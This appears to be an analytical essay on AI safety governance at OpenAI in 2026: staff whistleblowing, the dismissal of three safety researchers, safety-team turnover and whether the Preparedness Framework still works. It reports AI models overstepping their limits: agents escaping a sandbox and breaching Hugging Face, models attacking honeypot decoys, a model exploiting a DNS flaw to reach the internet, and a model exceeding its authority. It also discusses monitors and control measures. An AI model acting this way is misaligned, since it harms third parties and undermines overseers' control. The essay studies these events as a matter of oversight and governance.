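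In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked companies to create an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, to support a culture of open criticism, and to end agreements that punish criticism of a company's risks. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Companies have good reason to resist this last request, since an employee could misjudge both the risk and how secret the information is. The law already protects some disclosures, but staff may not know in advance whether it covers theirs.

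Anonymous reporting protects staff less than it seems to. If only five people know the result of a cyber test, a report that describes it accurately narrows the possible authors to those five. Staff therefore need protection that still works if colleagues guess who reported. In 2024 a letter published by Senator Schatz's office asked OpenAI whether it followed the strict non-retaliation policies it required of its suppliers.

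Staff also have to know what the company promised, or they could see a breach without recognising it. A former OpenAI employee said in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" and that they could never really tell what the company had promised.

Finally, somebody has to act on the report. The two employees who warned about monitoring in 2026 emailed top executives and got answers, so they did not need a hotline. They lacked a reader who could order a change and did not share responsibility for the release date. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could be that reader if such warnings reach it.

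### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three had worked to keep AI models possible to monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning in steps, called a chain of thought, which a person or another program can read for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led the writing of a paper urging companies to preserve this ability, and Wang was a co-author. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs in which models do more of their reasoning unseen. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and by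 August had helped to write a similar proposal. He says that he gave Greenblatt a copy of the second proposal that contained no company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised the two to speak.

Korbak and Greenblatt were also in contact over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI let METR conduct a limited investigation and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak had argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

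On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff questioned several employees, including these three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the three had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them.

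The researchers say that OpenAI gave its reasons only in conversation. The table combines the Journal's report with statements in Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason the researcher recalls hearing | Researcher's reply |
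|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Main technical contact for METR's investigation | The way he communicated with METR, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Hugging Face investigation; proposal on monitorable models | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets |
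| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team; campaign for slower development | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed published a letter on 8 October to board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the safety field. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations. Balesni wrote separately that he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety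 ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI denies this. In a statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express printed in full, its research leaders said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. They described a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and said that OpenAI had never dismissed anybody for raising concerns. The company told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said that it had no problem with Wang's email access in itself, so the reason for her dismissal is now less clear.

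Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three during a leak investigation, that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, or that Korbak used Signal. OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled or shown that any of it reached an outsider. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt also denies giving any to The Information, and nobody has publicly established who did.

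The timing and the lack of written reasons make retaliation plausible. All three had publicly criticised the direction of OpenAI or the industry, and Korbak had pressed for an outside investigation that was bound to embarrass the company. But OpenAI had tolerated this criticism for some time, and the article about Astra gave it an independent reason to look for a leak. The company may also have legal or personal reasons for keeping the details private, and the researchers don't know everything its investigators found. *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, in The Hans India, reports that Balesni later said part of him hoped for a more innocent explanation, that tired and paranoid people had run the investigation badly. OpenAI could also have been enforcing a genuine rule, but more harshly because the researchers were critics.

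OpenAI had used a similar justification before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, for allegedly leaking information. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said the company had told him he was fired rather than warned because of a memo he sent to the board about security. OpenAI denied that it fired him for raising concerns.

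Staff who remain at OpenAI have to decide how to behave without knowing which account is correct. Even if OpenAI is right that the three researchers seriously mishandled secrets, an evaluator who wants to tell METR about a worrying result does not know what they did wrong, and so cannot be sure of avoiding it. The evaluator does know that OpenAI dismissed its main contact with METR, apparently in part over how he talked to outsiders. The safest response for the evaluator is to say less, even where the rules would allow more, and there is a further reason to do so if the researchers are right.

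Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had described this fear, both of talking to third parties and of raising safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a stake in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI has not used the dismissals to end its work with outsiders, which the three had feared it might do. Later in October it disclosed a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers had worked inside the company. Such access is less useful, however, if the staff whom the assessors meet are afraid to speak freely.

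Twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, in a letter led by Representative Greg Casar on 29 October, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They also asked him to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. An answer to the last question would help current staff learn which conduct to avoid, even if it fully confirmed OpenAI's account.

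A company can also reduce the uncertainty in advance by telling staff what they may share. When Anthropic announced in October that METR staff would work inside the company, it said employees should share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures. That exception covers much of what the dispute at OpenAI was about, and an assessor may well think it too broad. But Anthropic's evaluators at least have a written rule to consult before they talk to METR.

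## Does a framework keep working when its team changes?

If a framework depends on a few people who know how to run its tests and will report unwelcome results, it can stop working when they leave or the company reassigns them, even if its text stays the same. OpenAI is the best company to study for this because, since 2024, it has closed or reorganized several safety teams and has had to make difficult decisions under its framework.

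### Four teams, one of which ran the framework

News reports often treat these closures as a series, although the four teams involved did very different work. The Next Web called the reported end of Preparedness the third time OpenAI had taken apart a safety structure, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Its *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) adds another team, Mission Alignment.

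| Team | Dates | What it did | What happened to it | Did it run the framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Researched how to control AI much more capable than people | OpenAI dissolved it after both its leaders left | No |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Its leader resigned, and other teams absorbed it | No sign that it did |
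| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Promoted the company's mission to staff and the public | OpenAI moved its six or seven staff to other teams | No |
| Preparedness | From 2023 | Tested models for catastrophic risks | Disputed: the Financial Times reports that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, which OpenAI denies | Yes |

The name of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is easy to misread. The Next Web describes the team as Superalignment's successor, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created it to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) gives it a wider purpose, which included keeping AI true to human intentions in high-stakes situations. Neither Platformer nor Çıtak describes the team as testing models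 against thresholds. OpenAI called the team's dissolution routine and said its members would do similar work in their new roles.

Only the change to Preparedness directly tests whether the framework keeps working after losing its staff. The other closures could still have weakened the framework. Superalignment, for example, was researching how to keep a model under control, which a company has to know before it can safely release one above a threshold.

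People also leave one at a time, and lists of closed teams don't include those departures. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. He had already left the company, so this was an outsider's estimate. He did not think the departures were coordinated, and described them as "people sort of individually giving up".

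### Who led Preparedness

Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023, and the company published the first version of its framework that December. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning. It told staff this was a bigger role in the research organisation, but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new role looked much less prominent than his old one.

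Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work. Around late March 2025, Candela stepped down to become what he called an "intern" on a team that applies AI to healthcare. OpenAI did not announce Mądry's removal or Candela's departure. Candela's departure became known about three weeks later, when he mentioned it on LinkedIn.

For about ten months after that, OpenAI had no publicly named head of Preparedness. It advertised the job in December 2025 with a salary of up to $555,000, and on 3 February 2026 Sam Altman announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). According to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*, Altman called him "by far the best candidate" he had met for the role and said they would make changes across the entire company. Scandinaro held the post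 for less than six months.

OpenAI kept using its framework while the most visible post attached to it was vacant, including for at least one significant decision. The company published version 2 in April 2025, a few weeks after Candela stepped down, although he had worked closely on the text before he left. In June 2025 OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and the company says it responded by strengthening safeguards, expanding its tests and working with outside experts.

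The likely reason is that the authority had moved to someone else. In April 2025 a spokesperson said that OpenAI had brought all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years. According to the spokesperson, Agarwal decided which safeguards an evaluation required, and several teams shared the testing and other preparedness work. OpenAI could manage without a head of Preparedness as long as the group had an experienced chair and the testers stayed.

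The disruption in July 2026 was more serious because several of these people left or changed jobs within weeks. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, whose work included the Preparedness evaluations, announced he was leaving. Agarwal also left that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, and Scandinaro lost his post. Agarwal's one-year term as chair should have ended in early 2026 unless OpenAI renewed it. Because the company does not publish the group's membership, outsiders cannot tell whether she was still its chair when she left, or who led it through the decisions in August.

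Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the wider reorganisation to staff in a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems. If coordination was the main problem, putting these teams under one manager made sense. But the change also left the next hard decision, which came about four weeks later, to people new to their roles.

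### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this on 18 August and said that its research leaders for the separate risks all reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) includes the same statement and an apology for the site's original story. Engadget understood that the only change to the team was Scandinaro's removal as head.

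The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW added the denial to its own article. TNW acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. Neither side disputes that separate leaders now handle the different risks. No one claims that OpenAI abandoned the work, and TNW found no sign that anyone had lost their job. Scandinaro stayed at the company to study the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

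Both accounts could be mostly right. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that several teams shared its preparedness work, so by 2026 "the Preparedness team" may have meant a head and a group of people spread across the company. If the head was no longer there, a journalist could fairly report that the team was gone, and the company could fairly reply that everyone else was still doing the same job.

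More important, it is unclear whether anyone still examines a model's severe risks as a whole. Jain is the obvious candidate, but she runs safety systems generally, a wider job than Scandinaro's. In its statement, OpenAI did not name a new head of Preparedness or say who combines these leaders' findings before they go to the Safety Advisory Group.

Even if the Financial Times is right, OpenAI did not necessarily break its framework. The framework puts the Safety Advisory Group, not the Preparedness team, in charge of overseeing it. OpenAI could close the team and still complete every formal step if other staff wrote the reports. Changes in OpenAI's decisions are therefore better evidence of whether the framework still works than changes in its organisation chart.

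### The breach that happened while the team existed

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before the team reportedly ended. The company was running internal cybersecurity evaluations, with safeguards reduced so it could see the full extent of what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

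The evaluation was ExploitGym, in which agents try to turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI later used its hardest tasks to build a new test with honeypots, decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned work. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of the runs that imitated the original setting, while Astra never did. Sol's result suggests that the breach was not a fluke. The test is limited as evidence about Astra because OpenAI designed it after learning what behaviour to look for, and so could also train against that behaviour.

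OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the breach through the monitoring system it built afterwards. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports. A replay cannot show whether staff would have intervened in that time, and developers can tune a monitor to an incident they have already studied. Still, the replay suggests that better monitoring could have given OpenAI enough warning.

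Two employees had warned executives about inadequate monitoring months earlier. OpenAI had a Preparedness team, a head of Preparedness and a published framework at the time, but none of these led to adequate monitoring. The worst known failure came before the later reorganisation, which is evidence against the view that OpenAI's safeguards failed when the company reorganised.

The breach does not prove that the team did its own job badly. Keeping agents inside a sandbox depends mainly on infrastructure and security, which the team may not have controlled. The framework also required little here, because OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. The lack of a Critical rating for these models is open to question, since they broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Whether their attack met the definition of Critical depends on how new their methods were and how well defended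 the company was.

The wider reorganisation had also begun by then. Wired reported Heidecke's departure and the new reporting lines on 10 July, so the breach is not clear evidence of how the old arrangement worked. It is a poor baseline for outsiders, because they cannot assume that the framework was working well before July and then check whether it got worse.

### Astra, the first test after the change

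About a week after the reported end of the team, OpenAI had to apply its framework to Astra, a model stronger than any it had assessed before. After a few days of testing and expert advice, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI says it then paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights.

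In its post of 1 September, OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face attack. Astra took no part in that attack, and the restrictions on it followed from the finding about the model itself. The restrictions are therefore better evidence than the pause that the threshold still mattered.

They also delayed work and required more computing power. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and that safety and alignment work would move first. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. These are the company's own figures, but a company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen less disruptive measures.

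Public pressure may still explain part of the response. In August OpenAI was answering questions about models that had just broken into another company, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If it had released a strong hacking model without visible precautions, regulators and investors would have noticed. The framework defines when a model is Critical, but OpenAI decides how much doubt justifies acting before the evidence is complete. A company under less scrutiny might have called the same early results inconclusive and carried on.

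A more cynical explanation is that the label is good advertising. A model that its maker calls critically capable may attract customers who want help with computer security. This can explain why OpenAI publicised the finding, but it explains the paused work less well, since customers could not see that work and gained nothing from the delay.

When OpenAI released Astra in September with limited cyber functions, it warned ordinary customers that its monitors might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt it, even in work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users could review the flagged action, but for developers using the programming interface, the task would stop. Customers run into these limits themselves, so they can confirm that some of the safeguards exist without relying on OpenAI's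 word.

Astra is good evidence that the written threshold still led to action after the staff changed, but weaker evidence that the procedure between the test and the decision still worked. OpenAI had not said who made the August decision when TNW examined the sequence of events. The research leaders could have raised the alarm and the Safety Advisory Group could have recommended each restriction, or Altman could have decided after talking to two or three people. The framework permits the chief executive to decide without the group, and the public announcements would look much the same either way.

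### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training exploited a misconfiguration in the domain name system, which matches website names to network addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. According to Business Today, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) ("OpenAI reveals a model's dangerous loss of control") reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order.

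In July, agents had more than 30 hours between escaping and breaking into Hugging Face, while in September a person was looking at the problem within about 20 minutes. This encouraging improvement came after the Preparedness team's reorganisation, but it does not show that the reorganisation helped, because OpenAI had spent the summer building monitors in response to the breach and would probably have done so without the reorganisation.

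Eight days after the September incident, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Of OpenAI's decisions since the change, giving up the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest evidence that it can still refuse to release a model. The company did so while competitors were launching their own models. It went ahead with Astra after finding safeguards that it considered sufficient.

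The decision's connection to the Preparedness Framework is less clear. The framework's thresholds measure a model's capabilities, but GPT-6.1 Astra fell short because of how it tended to behave. A model above the High threshold also needs adequate safeguards against misalignment, so a tendency to exceed its authority could have counted against release. But OpenAI's November account refers to its "safety standards" and to new processes, such as safety cases, that it had not yet written into a framework. The shelving may show that OpenAI was learning from its incidents outside the framework, in which case the framework had little to do with the company becoming more careful.

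Public pressure is also a stronger rival explanation here, because OpenAI had suffered two escapes by September. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence") reports that in December the company described its pause in training and evaluation as a costly choice, made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, while TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of security incidents. These accounts are compatible, since an embarrassing failure can force a company to take a costly precaution. Anthropic told TechCrunch that it had delayed the first stage of training for its new frontier models by six weeks, independently of any safety incident. A similar delay at OpenAI, prompted by a threshold in a year without security incidents, would be better evidence that its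 framework works.

| Event in 2026 | When | Evidence about the framework | Main rival explanation or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Before the reported change | A team and a written framework did not ensure adequate monitoring | Containment may have been another team's responsibility |
| Pause of some Astra work | About a week after | Early signs of a Critical capability led OpenAI to restrict its own research | Scrutiny after the breach made OpenAI more cautious |
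| Critical designation and limited release | September | The threshold affected the timing and terms of release | OpenAI judged its own safeguards, and the label may attract customers |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | OpenAI would still give up a planned release | Repeated incidents and newer standards, more than the framework, led to the decision |

### Handovers at other companies

Anthropic's procedure depends heavily on one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, so a change in that post could matter more than a change in a team. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded Sam McCandlish, then the chief technology officer. Anthropic announced the handover alongside a revised policy, so outsiders knew who was responsible before and after. OpenAI made no announcement when Mądry and Candela left their posts.

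The policy still influenced decisions under Kaplan. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for them. Its reasoning closely resembles OpenAI's about Astra, but Anthropic had not just experienced anything like the Hugging Face breach. The handover was a fairly easy test, though. Both men were co-founders who knew the policy well, McCandlish stayed at the company, and Anthropic kept the evaluation staff together. If the officer left suddenly for a competitor, Anthropic would learn more about how far its framework depends on individuals.

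Microsoft and Meta closed comparable teams in 2023. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team early that year, and Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November. Neither company published its framework until 2025, so these closures don't show whether a framework keeps working when its team changes.

Outsiders would find it difficult to detect a change of team at Google DeepMind or xAI. The members of Google DeepMind's councils can change while the framework's text stays the same, and xAI doesn't name its "risk owners", so the public would not know if one had left. A company that names the responsible person risks bad publicity whenever that person resigns, and OpenAI's record looks worse than its competitors' partly because more of its staff changes are public.

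### What survives, and what outsiders cannot see

OpenAI's written thresholds stayed the same when its team changed. In August and September 2026 it used the same definition of Critical that it had published in April 2025, just after Candela left and before Scandinaro arrived. Because the definition was written down, new staff could apply it, and readers could check that the company had not quietly raised the threshold for Astra.

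The standing committees survived too, at least in name. In November OpenAI still listed both the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee as part of its process, but their members have changed a great deal. When OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, its members included Altman and five senior employees, including Mądry. Altman had left the committee by that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. By April 2025 only two of the five employees still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI.

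Turnover can improve a committee. Altman's departure removed a conflict of interest, since the committee oversees decisions that he makes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. He said in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A member who says this in public seems unlikely to approve everything he is asked to. But Christiano also asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and his appointment does not yet provide any.

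Outsiders would find it much harder to verify that someone assesses the risks together. Suppose a model falls slightly short of Critical in cybersecurity and of High in self-improvement. Each research leader could correctly report that the model had not crossed a new threshold. But a model that can almost break into well-defended systems and can also speed up AI research might be more dangerous than either result suggests. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group may look for such combinations, but readers couldn't tell from a system card that reports each category separately.

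Outsiders also cannot measure how willing the remaining staff are to object. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made staff more cautious about objecting, whatever the reason for it. California's lawsuit alleges an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but no court has tested the claim. The number of models a company holds back does not show whether its staff are willing to object, because the number could be low either because evaluators are timid or because the models have few serious problems.

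A company can also lose expertise without outsiders noticing. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left after three and a half years at the company. He wrote in The Atlantic in October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It can keep publishing reports with the same headings, and readers may not notice if Robinson's successors miss problems he would have caught.

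The Astra assessment shows that OpenAI still had considerable skill in August. Its staff noticed that one test might have been contaminated and built a replacement within weeks. But the assessment began only days after the reported change, so most of the people involved had probably learned the work under the old arrangement. An assessment in late 2027, using tests designed by people who joined after Scandinaro's removal, would be better evidence of whether the framework can keep working after its staff change.

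## Is a separate team safer than spreading the work across other teams?

OpenAI has put separate research leaders in charge of different risks and has not named a new head of Preparedness. Whether this weakens its framework depends on whether the people who check for danger should form their own team or work among the engineers whose systems they check. Banks, NASA and Boeing faced this question before AI companies did.

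### The case for each arrangement

A separate team can add up risks that look tolerable one at a time. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, described what can happen when nobody does this (quoted in Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*). Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, senior managers at some firms knew about the subprime mortgages on their own books but did not realise they could also lose money on subprime mortgages through off-balance-sheet vehicles, trading partners and complex securities. Such a firm would have misjudged its total exposure even if every department had reported its own holdings correctly.

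Members of a separate team can also object more freely, because their manager does not have a product to ship.

Specialists inside other teams know their systems better than a central team does. An engineer who maintains a network could find the kind of misconfiguration that let an OpenAI model onto the internet in September 2026 and correct it the same day, whereas a central evaluator would first have to learn that the setting existed. Specialists who work alongside designers also hear about a design while it is still easy to change. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) reports a related criticism, that central risk teams may not realise they see only what the product side chooses to show them.

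A company can choose whom people report to separately from where they work. A central team can report to the head of product, and a specialist who sits beside product engineers all day can report to someone else, who sets their pay and hears their objections. A company can therefore get some of the benefits of both a separate team and spreading the work across other teams.

### The three lines of defence

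Many companies try to do this with a model called the three lines of defence. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, who are also responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists who advise them, monitor how they manage those risks and challenge them when they do it badly. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, checks the work of the other two lines and reports to the board.

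Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out how AI companies could use the model. Suppose the risk is that an agent escapes from its sandbox. The project's research lead is responsible for keeping the agent inside. A second-line specialist helps design the containment tests and says so if the results are not good enough. An internal auditor later checks a sample of training runs and tells the board if staff did not do the tests. Schuett advises against dividing the top responsibility for risk among several executives, because each may then feel less responsible.

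OpenAI does not describe its own bodies in these terms, but most of them have a place in the model:

| Part of the model | Closest equivalent at OpenAI | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Research and product teams | Whether anyone in these teams answers for a particular risk, or whether they leave that to safety staff |
| Second line | The research leaders for separate risks; the Safety Advisory Group | How independent they are: the research leaders belong to the research organisation, and the group's unnamed members may run first-line teams |
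| Third line | No body that OpenAI has clearly identified | Who checks that staff followed the framework |
| Board | The Safety and Security Committee and the full board | Whether they have a source of information other than the leadership |

The lack of a third line, internal audit, affects the board most. Outside directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they are supposed to oversee, so Schuett argues they need an independent ally inside the company. At OpenAI, the two employees' warning about monitoring went only to executives. An internal auditor could have taken it to the Safety and Security Committee.

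OpenAI may have internal auditors who already do some of this work, but if so, it has not said what part they play in its framework. Schuett found in 2022 that the large technology companies had audit teams that often neglected AI's risks to society, while research laboratories usually had no audit team. His *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) addresses the same problem. Outside evaluators can do some of an internal audit team's work, but they may lack context, and companies may not want to show them sensitive projects.

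In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence that internal audit alone does. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units that the auditors had not visited. But perceived risk is a weak measure, since an audit might reassure managers without making anything safer.

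Critics also say several layers of control can create a false sense of security, because the people in each layer assume another layer will catch the problem. A company that added an audit team and then relaxed its other checks could end up less safe than before.

### Evidence from banks

Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they scored the strength of each bank's risk function on six points:

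- whether it had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

They combined the six into an index and compared it with each bank's tail risk, measured as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the following year was between 5.4% and 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical method. For an average bank, that would reduce the average fall on those worst days from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during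 it.

This is a modest but useful effect, if the risk function caused it. The study is observational, and a cautious bank might both take fewer risks and pay its chief risk officer well. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the influence of any culture that stays the same. They also predicted each bank's score from changes at other banks of similar size, which the bank's own attitude to risk should not have affected. The link held in both tests, but they concede that it is very difficult to separate the risk function's effect from that of changing attitudes to risk. Banks with stronger risk functions also appeared at first to hold fewer of the riskier mortgage securities, but that link was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled more fully for bank size, which weakens the case that the risk function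 was the cause.

The index does not record whether a bank's other risk staff worked in one department or among the traders, so the study does not show which arrangement is safer. It provides more evidence about the people at the top. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, so having one could not explain why some banks did better in the crisis than others. Lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in those years were associated mainly with a more experienced and active board committee, while higher profits were associated with a better-paid risk officer. If the same holds for AI companies, OpenAI's choice of head of Preparedness may matter less than how closely its Safety and Security Committee pays attention.

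The banks also give reason to doubt that companies reform after a bad experience. Those with the highest tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk functions more than other banks did in the following years.

### NASA after the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that investigators found a "broken safety culture" at NASA, in which cost and schedule had taken priority over safety. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended that NASA create an independent Technical Engineering Authority.

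According to the text that Spaceflight Now published, the board wanted this authority to set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body that could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies, analyse hazards across the whole system and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, explained that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". NASA quotes the board's condition that the authority "should have no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

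OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has some of these duties, but the chief executive can overrule it, whereas the shuttle's managers could not have granted themselves an exception. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closer to that arrangement because the officer must approve the relevant releases.

The board's proposal is the strongest support here for a separate body, but it is expert judgement after an accident. Investigating how people made a particular set of decisions cannot show that they would have decided better under a different structure. The board also wanted to leave safety work with the shuttle's engineers and have someone else control the standards and exceptions.

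### Boeing's delegated engineers

Boeing has the closest parallel to specialists who work inside other teams. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegates part of this work to more than 1,000 people at Boeing. They inspect aircraft, approve designs and witness tests on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing controls their pay and careers.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the roughly six minutes before the first crash. According to a 2020 report by the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee, one of the delegated engineers had asked about repeated activation during development. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed the possibility and judged it no worse than a single activation.

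This partly supports placing specialists inside other teams, since an engineer who knew the aircraft asked the right question before it entered service. But the engineer either had no way to make Boeing test its assumption or did not use one.

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing's structure did not ensure that staff doing work delegated by the FAA were adequately independent. In some cases, the same engineer worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA, according to a passage from the report quoted by World of Aviation.

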